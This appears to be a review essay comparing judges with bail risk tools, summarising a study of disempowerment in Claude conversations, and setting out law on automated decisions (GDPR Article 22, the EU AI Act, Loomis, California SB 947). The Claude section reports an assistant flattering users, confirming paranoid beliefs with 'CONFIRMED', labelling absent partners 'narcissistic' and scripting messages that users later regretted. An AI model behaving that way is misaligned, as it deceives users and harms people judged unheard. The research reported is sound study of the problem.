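- After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released fewer *unrelated* defendants for several shifts. The stronger judges' release rates hardly changed.

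In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and money.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would have trouble identifying them. Experience, politics and legal training did not predict performance, although former police officers did worse. The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to identify the top 10% reliably. The "high-skill" group in these comparisons contains every judge except those the researchers could classify as worse than the tool with at least 90% probability. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to use the relevant facts, or adding those facts to the tool. Adding them would improve the tool but leave judges with less to contribute.

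### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed data on 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return to court. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool based on age and criminal history.

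Random selection avoids part of the selective labels problem. The groups with and without the recommendation should contain the same share of people who would behave if released. So if the judge releases 20 more of these people with the recommendation than without it, 20 fewer of them must have faced cash bail, although nobody can identify them.

Seeing the tool's recommendation changed some of the judge's decisions. The judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases without seeing the recommendation, and in 24.5% after seeing it. But the error rates for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes did not change significantly. Even the best rule the researchers found for when to show the judge a recommendation would have cut errors in predicting new crimes by only about one percentage point.

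The tool never decided a case alone, so the researchers calculated a range for how it would have performed. Across that range, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They then gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model that is now well out of date. It was also harsher than the judge and made more errors overall. But it was instructed to require cash bail if the risks were "too high", with no definition of "too high", so its harshness may be due as much to the instructions as to poor prediction.

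### Why the two studies can disagree

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A points score developed on the city's own defendants | The Public Safety Assessment, with a formula for turning scores into recommendations |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signed promise or cash bail |
| Misconduct | Missed court dates and new arrests together | Missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes separately |
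| Tool alone compared with | Judges who saw its output, at the same release rate | The judge, with and without its output, at the tool's own cut-off |
| Result | Most judges did worse than the tool | The tool did worse than the judge, mainly through unnecessary cash bail |

The difference in strictness probably matters most. The tool recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases that the Dane County judge decided without help, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A tool set to be harsher than the judge will produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed. If Dane County had set its tool to recommend bail in only a quarter of cases, the tool might have performed as well as the judge.

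This is also why the weight given to each kind of error matters in Dane County but not in the other study. In Dane County, the judge and the tool made different mixes of errors. The other study held the release rate fixed, so whoever makes fewer errors of one kind also makes fewer of the other.

The trial has the sounder design because it doesn't rely on extrapolating to a point where there is little data. But it was an interim analysis of about 40% of the enrolled cases, in a single county, while the other study had twenty times as many cases. Neither study gives a court elsewhere much reason to assume that its judges are better or worse than its tool. The court would have to test both, using the cut-off it plans to set for the tool.

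### A recommendation without new information

In both places the judges received a prediction and a recommendation together. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated their effects by studying a change in Kentucky, where judges already had access to the risk categories. In June 2011 the state legislature, seeking to reduce jail spending, passed a law recommending no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The score stayed the same. Before the law, judges had released only 32% of these defendants without money bail.

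Albright compared decisions before and after the law for defendants just below the high-risk line, who gained a lenient recommendation, and defendants just above it, who did not. Lenient decisions became about 40% more common for those just below the line. Some of that rise could have come from the law's other provision, which required judges to consider the score, since a few had apparently been ignoring it. Albright estimates that judges were already using the score in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. If judges had been lenient with 32 of every 100 such defendants, that increase would mean roughly 10 to 13 more lenient decisions per 100.

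She also looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the category added no new information, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a violent crime, the error is public, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. After the law took effect, a judge who released the wrong person could share the blame with the legislature. Evidence from elections fits this account. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants, and then returned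 to normal.

But Kentucky's judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Albright's results show that something other than better prediction changed the judges' behaviour, but don't clearly show whether it was fear of blame or deference to the legislature.

On either explanation, power moved from judges to the legislature, although judges could still set money bail in any case. Many defendants were released, and the public arguably gained influence because its elected representatives had made the change openly. Recommendations can also be used against the people they concern. Albright cites research on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after officials removed the option to recommend release from their tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

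The gains in Kentucky were also uneven. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Judges decided every case until 2013, when the state began using a programme called Administrative Release, which applied automatically to eligible defendants, as Albright (2025) describes in separate work.

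### How much the tools have changed

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model would have cut crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their lapses.

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), Kentucky's release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Albright's larger figure is compatible with this because it counts decisions not to set money bail, and some of those defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway.

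Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration fell by 37%. If courts had been jailing 30% of people, that would lower the share to about 21%, which is more than a modest drop. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers reasonably give more weight to the null result from Dane County.

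The review also finds little sign that judges rely on the tools too much, since judges often override them and the influence of one sentencing tool in Virginia faded over time. This is probably right on average but may not hold for defendants near a cut-off, and the review doesn't discuss Albright's study. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and just below that cut-off had almost the same predicted risk, so whoever set it had considerable power over them.

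### Is accuracy the right measure of a judge?

Bail is a good setting for evaluating judges by how well they predict misconduct, because the law in the mid-Atlantic city allows them to consider only that risk. At sentencing, as in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, a judge may also consider punishment and deterrence, so a sentence that doesn't match the defendant's risk of reoffending isn't necessarily a mistake.

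Even for bail, the records measure misconduct imperfectly. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and people who live where police patrol heavily are more likely to be caught for the same behaviour. A judge who allowed for this might be right about a defendant but look inaccurate in the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed court dates more, because records of those depend less on policing.

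Accuracy also doesn't measure how many people a judge detains, which matters most to many defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, so a defendant's chance of staying in jail depended heavily on which judge was on shift. The researchers estimate that using the tool at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The $58 million doesn't subtract the cost of any extra offences, and both estimates are rough. Still, the gap suggests that deciding how much risk to accept could matter far more than predicting risk a little better.

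The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as correct if the defendant would have misbehaved when released without it. Some of those defendants would have misbehaved with cash bail too, perhaps after paying it, so a decision counted as correct may prevent nothing. The stronger judges in the other study often ordered treatment or supervision instead, so part of a good judge's skill may be changing what a defendant does next.

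Accuracy also affects whether people accept a decision, but it may not be enough. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of risk scores, warns that a score that misrepresents somebody's risk can undermine the standing of the judge who uses it. Defenders of role-reversible judgement would want a human to decide however good the tool became. But the defendants in the mid-Atlantic city already had a human judge, who had usually decided before they could speak. Replacing that judge with the tool would hardly have reduced their chance to be heard. Letting them speak first would have given them some influence over the decision. It might also have made the decisions more accurate, since defendants know things about their health, addictions and finances that are missing from the tool's data.

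## Disempowerment in everyday conversations with AI assistants

A court chooses the tool that scores a defendant, whereas people choose for themselves to ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner, and they are free to ignore the answer. They are usually also the ones whose lives will change, but they could still lose power over the decision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

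### What counts as situational disempowerment

The researchers define *situational disempowerment* as a matter of degree. People are more disempowered the more that:

1. they are mistaken about the facts,
2. they judge things by values that aren't really theirs, or
3. they act in ways that don't fit what they value.

A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone further in any of these directions. "Situational" means that the researchers take a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not situationally disempowered, even though he has very little power.

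Their main example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when in fact endangered species live there. Or he might know the facts and care about the forest, but give in during the conversation to the view that economic needs come first, without really holding it. Or he might understand the facts and stay true to his values but, short of time, submit a public comment written by the assistant that misstates his position. An assistant that pushed a supporter of the project into opposing it would disempower him just as much.

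In the third case, he could have written his own comment, and he can still write another. The definition concerns how an episode turns out, so people can count as disempowered without losing any ability.

For the same reason, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS receiver still knows where she is and can go where she wants. But someone who can no longer begin an honest conversation with his sister without a script has probably lost a skill he needs.

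Deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment either, because children reasonably defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to follow someone else's lead. Our claimant with multiple sclerosis could let an assistant write her whole appeal without being disempowered under this definition, provided the letter described her condition correctly and asked for what she wanted.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

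The researchers could rarely see what users valued or what they did after closing the chat, so they mostly rated *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of the three results. Doctors have this potential too, since they control a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. Whether they actually disempower the patient depends on how they use that control.

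The sample came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help, and those in which the user meant harm. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so researchers did not have to read anyone's chats.

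The examples below come from the rating instructions, and the rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential for | Example of moderate | Example of severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant repeatedly tells a forgetful user that they could very well have ADHD | The assistant confirms that a user's dead mother is sending financial advice | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
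| Value judgment distortion | A user asks again and again whether they wronged their family over a wedding | A user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | A user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe kind therefore appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The share with at least one of the three could range from 1 in 1,300, if they always occur together, to about 1 in 700, if they never do. Sharma and colleagues point out that small rates can still involve many people. At 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 is about 76,000 conversations.

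### Relationships, regret and a rising trend

Disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a rate closer to 9.5%). The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations but had a rate below 1%.

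Claude distorted reality more often through sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them when it should have challenged them, than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and their suspicions then grew. On questions of value, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". On questions of action, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

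Users mostly asked Claude to judge for them. Anthropic stresses that they did so voluntarily, and that Claude obliged when it could have sent the question back to them. This was less voluntary for the partner whom Claude called a narcissist after hearing one side of a quarrel. Like a claimant who never learns that there was a hearing, the partner had no chance to respond, and the study didn't measure this kind of loss.

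The researchers also rated four *amplifying factors*, which are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the assistant appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe *authority projection*, in which users treat it as a master or a god, in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential generally became more common as each factor became more severe. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, and the scales overlap. A user who writes "I trust your judgment more than mine" shows signs of both authority projection and value judgment distortion, so some of the correlation comes from the overlap itself.

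A few conversations showed signs that users had actually been disempowered. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief. In about 270 conversations (0.018%), users had acted under Claude's influence and regretted it. Many had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners, former partners or relatives. Some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their intuition.

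To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Conversations on high-risk topics also became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those topics too.

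The researchers don't claim to know what caused the rise. It followed the release of two new Claude models in May, but was more gradual than a switch of models would suggest. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or the mix of rated conversations may have changed, because fewer people complain about simple failures as models improve, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 76% to 84% over the period, which fits this last explanation.

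### What happens when developers train on approval

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of rated conversations. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, on all three scales. It was also higher when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but this was to be expected because the researchers identified those cases partly by the regret.

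Developers use people's preferences to train assistants. They commonly collect judgments about which answers people like, train a *preference model* to predict those judgments, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. If people like being told that they are right, the assistant learns to tell them so, even though its developers didn't intend this.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People may also rate personal conversations higher because they enjoy talking about their lives more than debugging code, although the same pattern appeared within each topic.

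They therefore tested a preference model directly. They wrote 360 artificial conversations, chosen as likely to draw out disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to select the top-rated reply from a random batch of those replies. The larger the batch, the more the result depends on the preference model's ratings.

Suppose half of the replies are disempowering. A preference model that always avoids them will pick one only if the whole batch is disempowering, which happens 25% of the time with two replies and about 6% with four. A model whose choices are unrelated to disempowerment will pick a disempowering reply half the time, whatever the batch size. Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, behaved much more like the second model. Choosing from larger batches did not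 change the rate much.

That is better than one might expect from the thumbs-up ratings, but it means this part of training did little to discourage the behaviour. The result is also imprecise, because the automated grader sometimes passed a reply just for adding "but you know best" to the same advice.

Developers can train against flattery more directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic trained Claude on artificial relationship conversations built around that kind of pressure. In a test based on real conversations in which older models had flattered the user, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.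 The company doesn't credit the new training with the whole improvement, because the two models also differed in other ways.

Making assistants flatter users less would not solve the entire problem, because a user can still hand over every decision to an assistant that never flatters her.

### How far to trust the figures

The severe rates are less certain than they appear. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus's ratings matched this person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. One-level errors matter because moderate cases are far more common than severe ones. If Opus had marked just one in fifty moderate cases of action distortion as severe, those mistakes alone would account for the entire severe rate, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to detect an error that rare. In a separate test, the first screening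 step also made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings are imperfect and present them as a broad picture. The differences between topics are large enough to hold even if many ratings are wrong, but I would not rely much on the difference between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 2,100.

In addition, a Claude model graded conversations with other Claude models. If they share a blind spot about what a balanced answer looks like, the grader will miss it. A single human labeller can't rule this out or show how often two people would disagree.

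Most of the conversations flagged for their potential to disempower people may have done no harm. The researchers argue that their counts of actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the same chat to mention it. This is reasonable for regretted actions. But the study didn't count the people whom Claude helped to understand their situation or to say what they meant, so it can't show whether the typical user gains or loses power.

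People who use chatbots every day often say they feel more capable of doing what they want. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), from researchers at Google and the consultancy Gemic, followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They consistently linked their continued use to this feeling, which often outweighed their worries about accuracy. Such reports deserve some weight because people know things about their own lives that no transcript contains, but the users who had adopted false beliefs were also pleased with their conversations.

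Studying transcripts one at a time misses effects that build up over months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only give advice. Its control over the user grows as she stops second-guessing it, so checking that no single answer can do much harm will miss the danger. A single transcript can also make a user look more dependent than she is, for example if she later asked two friends and ignored Claude's advice. Sharma and colleagues agree that future studies should follow users across conversations, interview them and run randomised trials.

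Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which sells Claude, the product they were studying, and holds the data. The other two had earlier argued that whole societies could gradually lose influence to AI, so they had some stake in finding disempowerment. The published results are not flattering to Claude. The team released its rating instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants, but outsiders still can't recheck the original conversations.

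The hardest objection is that calling a person's value judgment inauthentic requires a standard for what is authentic. Sharma and colleagues answer that values are personal and that each person has to discover their own. So they check whether a user handed the judgment over to Claude, not whether the user's values match a list of correct ones. They count actual value distortion only if the user later disowns the new value and blames Claude for it, and they found no such cases in the main sample.

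This avoids imposing values on users but relies heavily on their regret. People may never regret an outlook they slowly took on from an assistant, and a bad week may make them regret an honest change of mind.

The rating instructions also favour a particular idea of good advice, in which the assistant asks questions and withholds its verdict, so a frank answer can score worse than flattery. In one example, a user stopped replying to someone after three dates and asks if that was wrong. If the assistant says yes, the exchange counts as mild value judgment distortion. When a user complains about a colleague and the assistant simply agrees, the distortion is rated as none, because the user already held that view.

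### Proposals for recovering independent judgment

Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants periodically ask users how they feel about relying on the assistant, and that training reward long-term results over immediate satisfaction, but they tested neither proposal. Anthropic adds that users need to learn to notice when they are giving up their judgment.

Warning labels are the easiest way to help them notice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and this could harm their relationships.

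The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The stronger warnings lowered trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but people remained about as sure that they had been in the right and were no more willing to repair the conflict. Evidently, people can know that an AI is flattering them and still be influenced by it. The warnings may have helped a little, since the plausible range for their effect on how sure people were included a drop of up to 0.2 standard deviations.

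Warnings may work better against an assistant that argues with the user than against one that agrees, perhaps because people find it easier to resist an opponent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned people to read a general warning or nothing before they talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views, and the warning gave some protection.

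Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that learners have to experience AI's failures in a controlled setting, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ, because being told about them is not enough. In his course for 57 students, one student let an AI design a whole application, which then failed during a live demonstration. Afterwards the student designed the structure himself and used AI only for the parts. The course had no comparison group, and Komissarov describes the idea as untested for AI.

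Similar training against misinformation has a better record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 33 experiments, which found that the training made people better at telling reliable content from unreliable. But in five other studies, learning to recognise emotional manipulation didn't help people judge what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy, even though they got better at spotting the manipulation. Most of this research used fixed material such as social media posts, whereas a conversation mixes good advice with bad and the user has to respond during it.

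*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "recovery mechanism" built into the assistant. When the user asks, the assistant stops producing output, gives her quiet time to think, and returns the decision to her. In a simpler version, people must commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. A doctor would enter a diagnosis first, and someone arguing with her sister could write her own message before asking for a draft.

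The full mechanism is untested, but in earlier experiments, designs that forced people to think first reduced their reliance on wrong AI suggestions during a session. Nobody has shown that any design prevents the slow loss of ability over months or years. Participants also found the designs more effortful and liked them less, so a company that trained or redesigned its assistant to please users would have a reason to leave them out.

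## How the law tests whether a human decided

People can stop asking a chatbot for advice, but a benefit claimant can't opt out of the software her agency uses. Legislators and courts have therefore concentrated on decisions that institutions make about people. Many of their rules depend on whether a human made the decision, but the rules differ on what counts as a human decision. The same agency procedure could give our claimant with multiple sclerosis a human decision under one law but not under another.

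### Article 22 and its forerunners

France passed an early version of the rule in 1978, after a scandal over a government plan to link citizens' files. The law barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, but it let government offices and companies use such a profile as long as it wasn't the *sole* basis for the decision. The EU applied the weaker rule to everyone, including courts, in its 1995 Data Protection Directive and kept it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

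Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An automatic refusal of a loan falls under it, but an ordinary online advert usually doesn't. It covers fixed formulas as well as machine learning. The EU's Court of Justice reads it as a ban, so people don't have to object before it protects them. There are three exceptions:

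1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. For sensitive data, such as health records, an organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

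Our claimant's file is full of health data. If she lived in an EU country, her agency could not decide on its own to let software set her hours of help, but parliament could pass a law allowing it. Article 22 therefore leaves much of the choice to the public, through its legislature, and gives her only limited protection from automation itself.

The word "solely" in Article 22 could leave our claimant with fewer rights when an official is involved than when none is. Suppose the agency has an official approve every award, and the official clicks "approve" 200 times a day. If that counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the claimant loses the article's safeguards.

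Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a person's presence alone isn't enough. The guidelines don't bind courts.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

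The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. SCHUFA made the calculation automatically.
3. The score affected the applicant significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.
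4. So producing the score was itself an automated decision, since the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection if the bank alone counted as the decision-maker. The applicant could then have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In 2025 the Court went further in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the scorer actually applied to their data, and that providing a complicated formula does not meet this requirement.

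The *SCHUFA* ruling makes it harder to pass off a machine's decision as a human's by having a person sign it, but the Court did not say how much reliance on a machine's output counts as drawing "strongly" on it. The rate at which officials agree with a tool is a poor measure of reliance. An official might agree with it 95% of the time because she copies its answers, or because most cases are easy and she reaches the same answers independently. A better measure is how often she would have decided differently without the tool.

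The GDPR doesn't apply to American courts, but the bail research shows how difficult its test would be to apply there. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the tool only somewhat less often after seeing its recommendation, which hardly looks like drawing strongly on it. In the mid-Atlantic city, however, the recommendation seems to have settled the outcome for about one in seven defendants near the cut-off. A court that looked only at the average defendant could miss these cases.

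Australia's new NDIS planning model would be a much easier case. Officials can't change the budget the tool produces, so they would be drawing on it about as strongly as anyone can.

### Proposals to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The new wording would have replaced people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also have let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A bank that employed loan officers could then have automated its loan refusals without showing that it needed to.

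The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved away from this in its first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, dated 20 February 2026. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had opposed those changes and welcomed the news. The German article *Datenschutz-Reform* gave the same account but cautioned that the draft was only a first signal of what governments wanted.

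The Council has probably kept the substance of Article 22 in its negotiating position, which it agreed on 21 October 2026 and announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, covers the proposed changes on personal data, scientific research, sensitive data and breach reports, but mentions none to Article 22. The summary may have left some changes out, because by June the draft already amended fourteen articles of the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Still, if governments had restored such a contested change, the summary would probably have mentioned it.

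None of this has changed the law yet. When SCL wrote its summary, the European Parliament had not adopted its position, and negotiations with the Council could not begin until it did. The negotiators could still restore the Commission's version.

Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general ban with permission to make most solely automated decisions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule now applies mainly to sensitive data. A British lender can therefore automate a refusal more freely than a German one, but an agency using our claimant's medical records would still need her explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest.

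The British Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly, as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token approval shouldn't count as involvement. But a government minister can make regulations about what is meaningful. The Act also shifts work onto the person affected. Under the old rule, a human might have made the decision from the start, but now the person has to ask for a human afterwards. As Huq pointed out about appeals, the people who ask may be those with the most time and education rather than the best cases.

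### Being able to stop the machine

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems whether or not a human makes the final decision, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
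- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some work in courts. The Act may not cover a simple formula written entirely by people, because it may not count as AI, but Article 22 would still cover it.

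Article 14 directly protects the official's power, but it protects the claimant's only indirectly. An agency could give its officials a working override button, train them to use it and still have a system whose output nobody ever changes. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since planted errors misled even doctors who had taken a course in AI. The Act also gives the person affected the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain significant decisions, even if a human took part.

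The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false matches. But if the same blurry photograph misleads both, they could accept as many as 20%. The second check is much more useful if the second checker doesn't know what the first one decided.

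Most of these duties don't apply yet because the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to SCL, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or benefits, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In the meantime, a claimant in the EU must rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

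### A sentence with a risk score in it

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. The best-known court ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee from a traffic officer. A report to the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

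Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that they were based on data about groups, and that the tool took his sex into account. The court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges could consider a risk score as long as it was not *determinative*. They could not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. Reports containing the scores also had to carry warnings, including that the method was secret, that the scores described groups and that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

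This test is hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use a score when considering whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community, but that is very close to deciding whether to imprison him. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but neither he nor Loomis could check whether this was true. A judge can find independent reasons for a sentence in a criminal record, including some that would have seemed less serious if the score had been low.

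The 1978 French rule would probably have given Loomis a better argument, because it barred courts from using an automated personality profile as a basis for judging behaviour, even alongside other evidence. But it would also have stopped judges from using a good tool, including when a low score might have kept someone out of prison.

### Solely and primarily in California

California's legislature tried to draw the line more precisely for employers in Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from bill author Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, said it would be the first such law in the country if enacted. The law covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, but its rules on human review don't cover hiring.

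The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, forbids an employer to "rely solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on the output must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

Suppose a warehouse's software flags a worker for dismissal because her scanner was idle for long periods. If the software triggers the dismissal without human review, the employer has relied solely on it and broken the law. If a manager dismisses her mainly because of the flag, a human has to corroborate it. The employer must then give her written notice that it relied primarily on the system, with the name or number of a person to contact. She can also request a description of the data about her that the system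 used. If the flag was only one of several equally important reasons, none of these duties apply.

The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". In *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote that an earlier bill, SB 7, also lacked clear guidance on the line between the two. A version of SB 7 that the California State Assembly analysed would have avoided some of this difficulty by forbidding employers to rely even primarily on an automated system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025.

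SB 947 deals with the uncertainty partly by shifting the burden of proof. Once a worker or the state shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is an important advantage for workers, who can't see how much weight a manager gave to a score, and it gives employers a reason to keep records.

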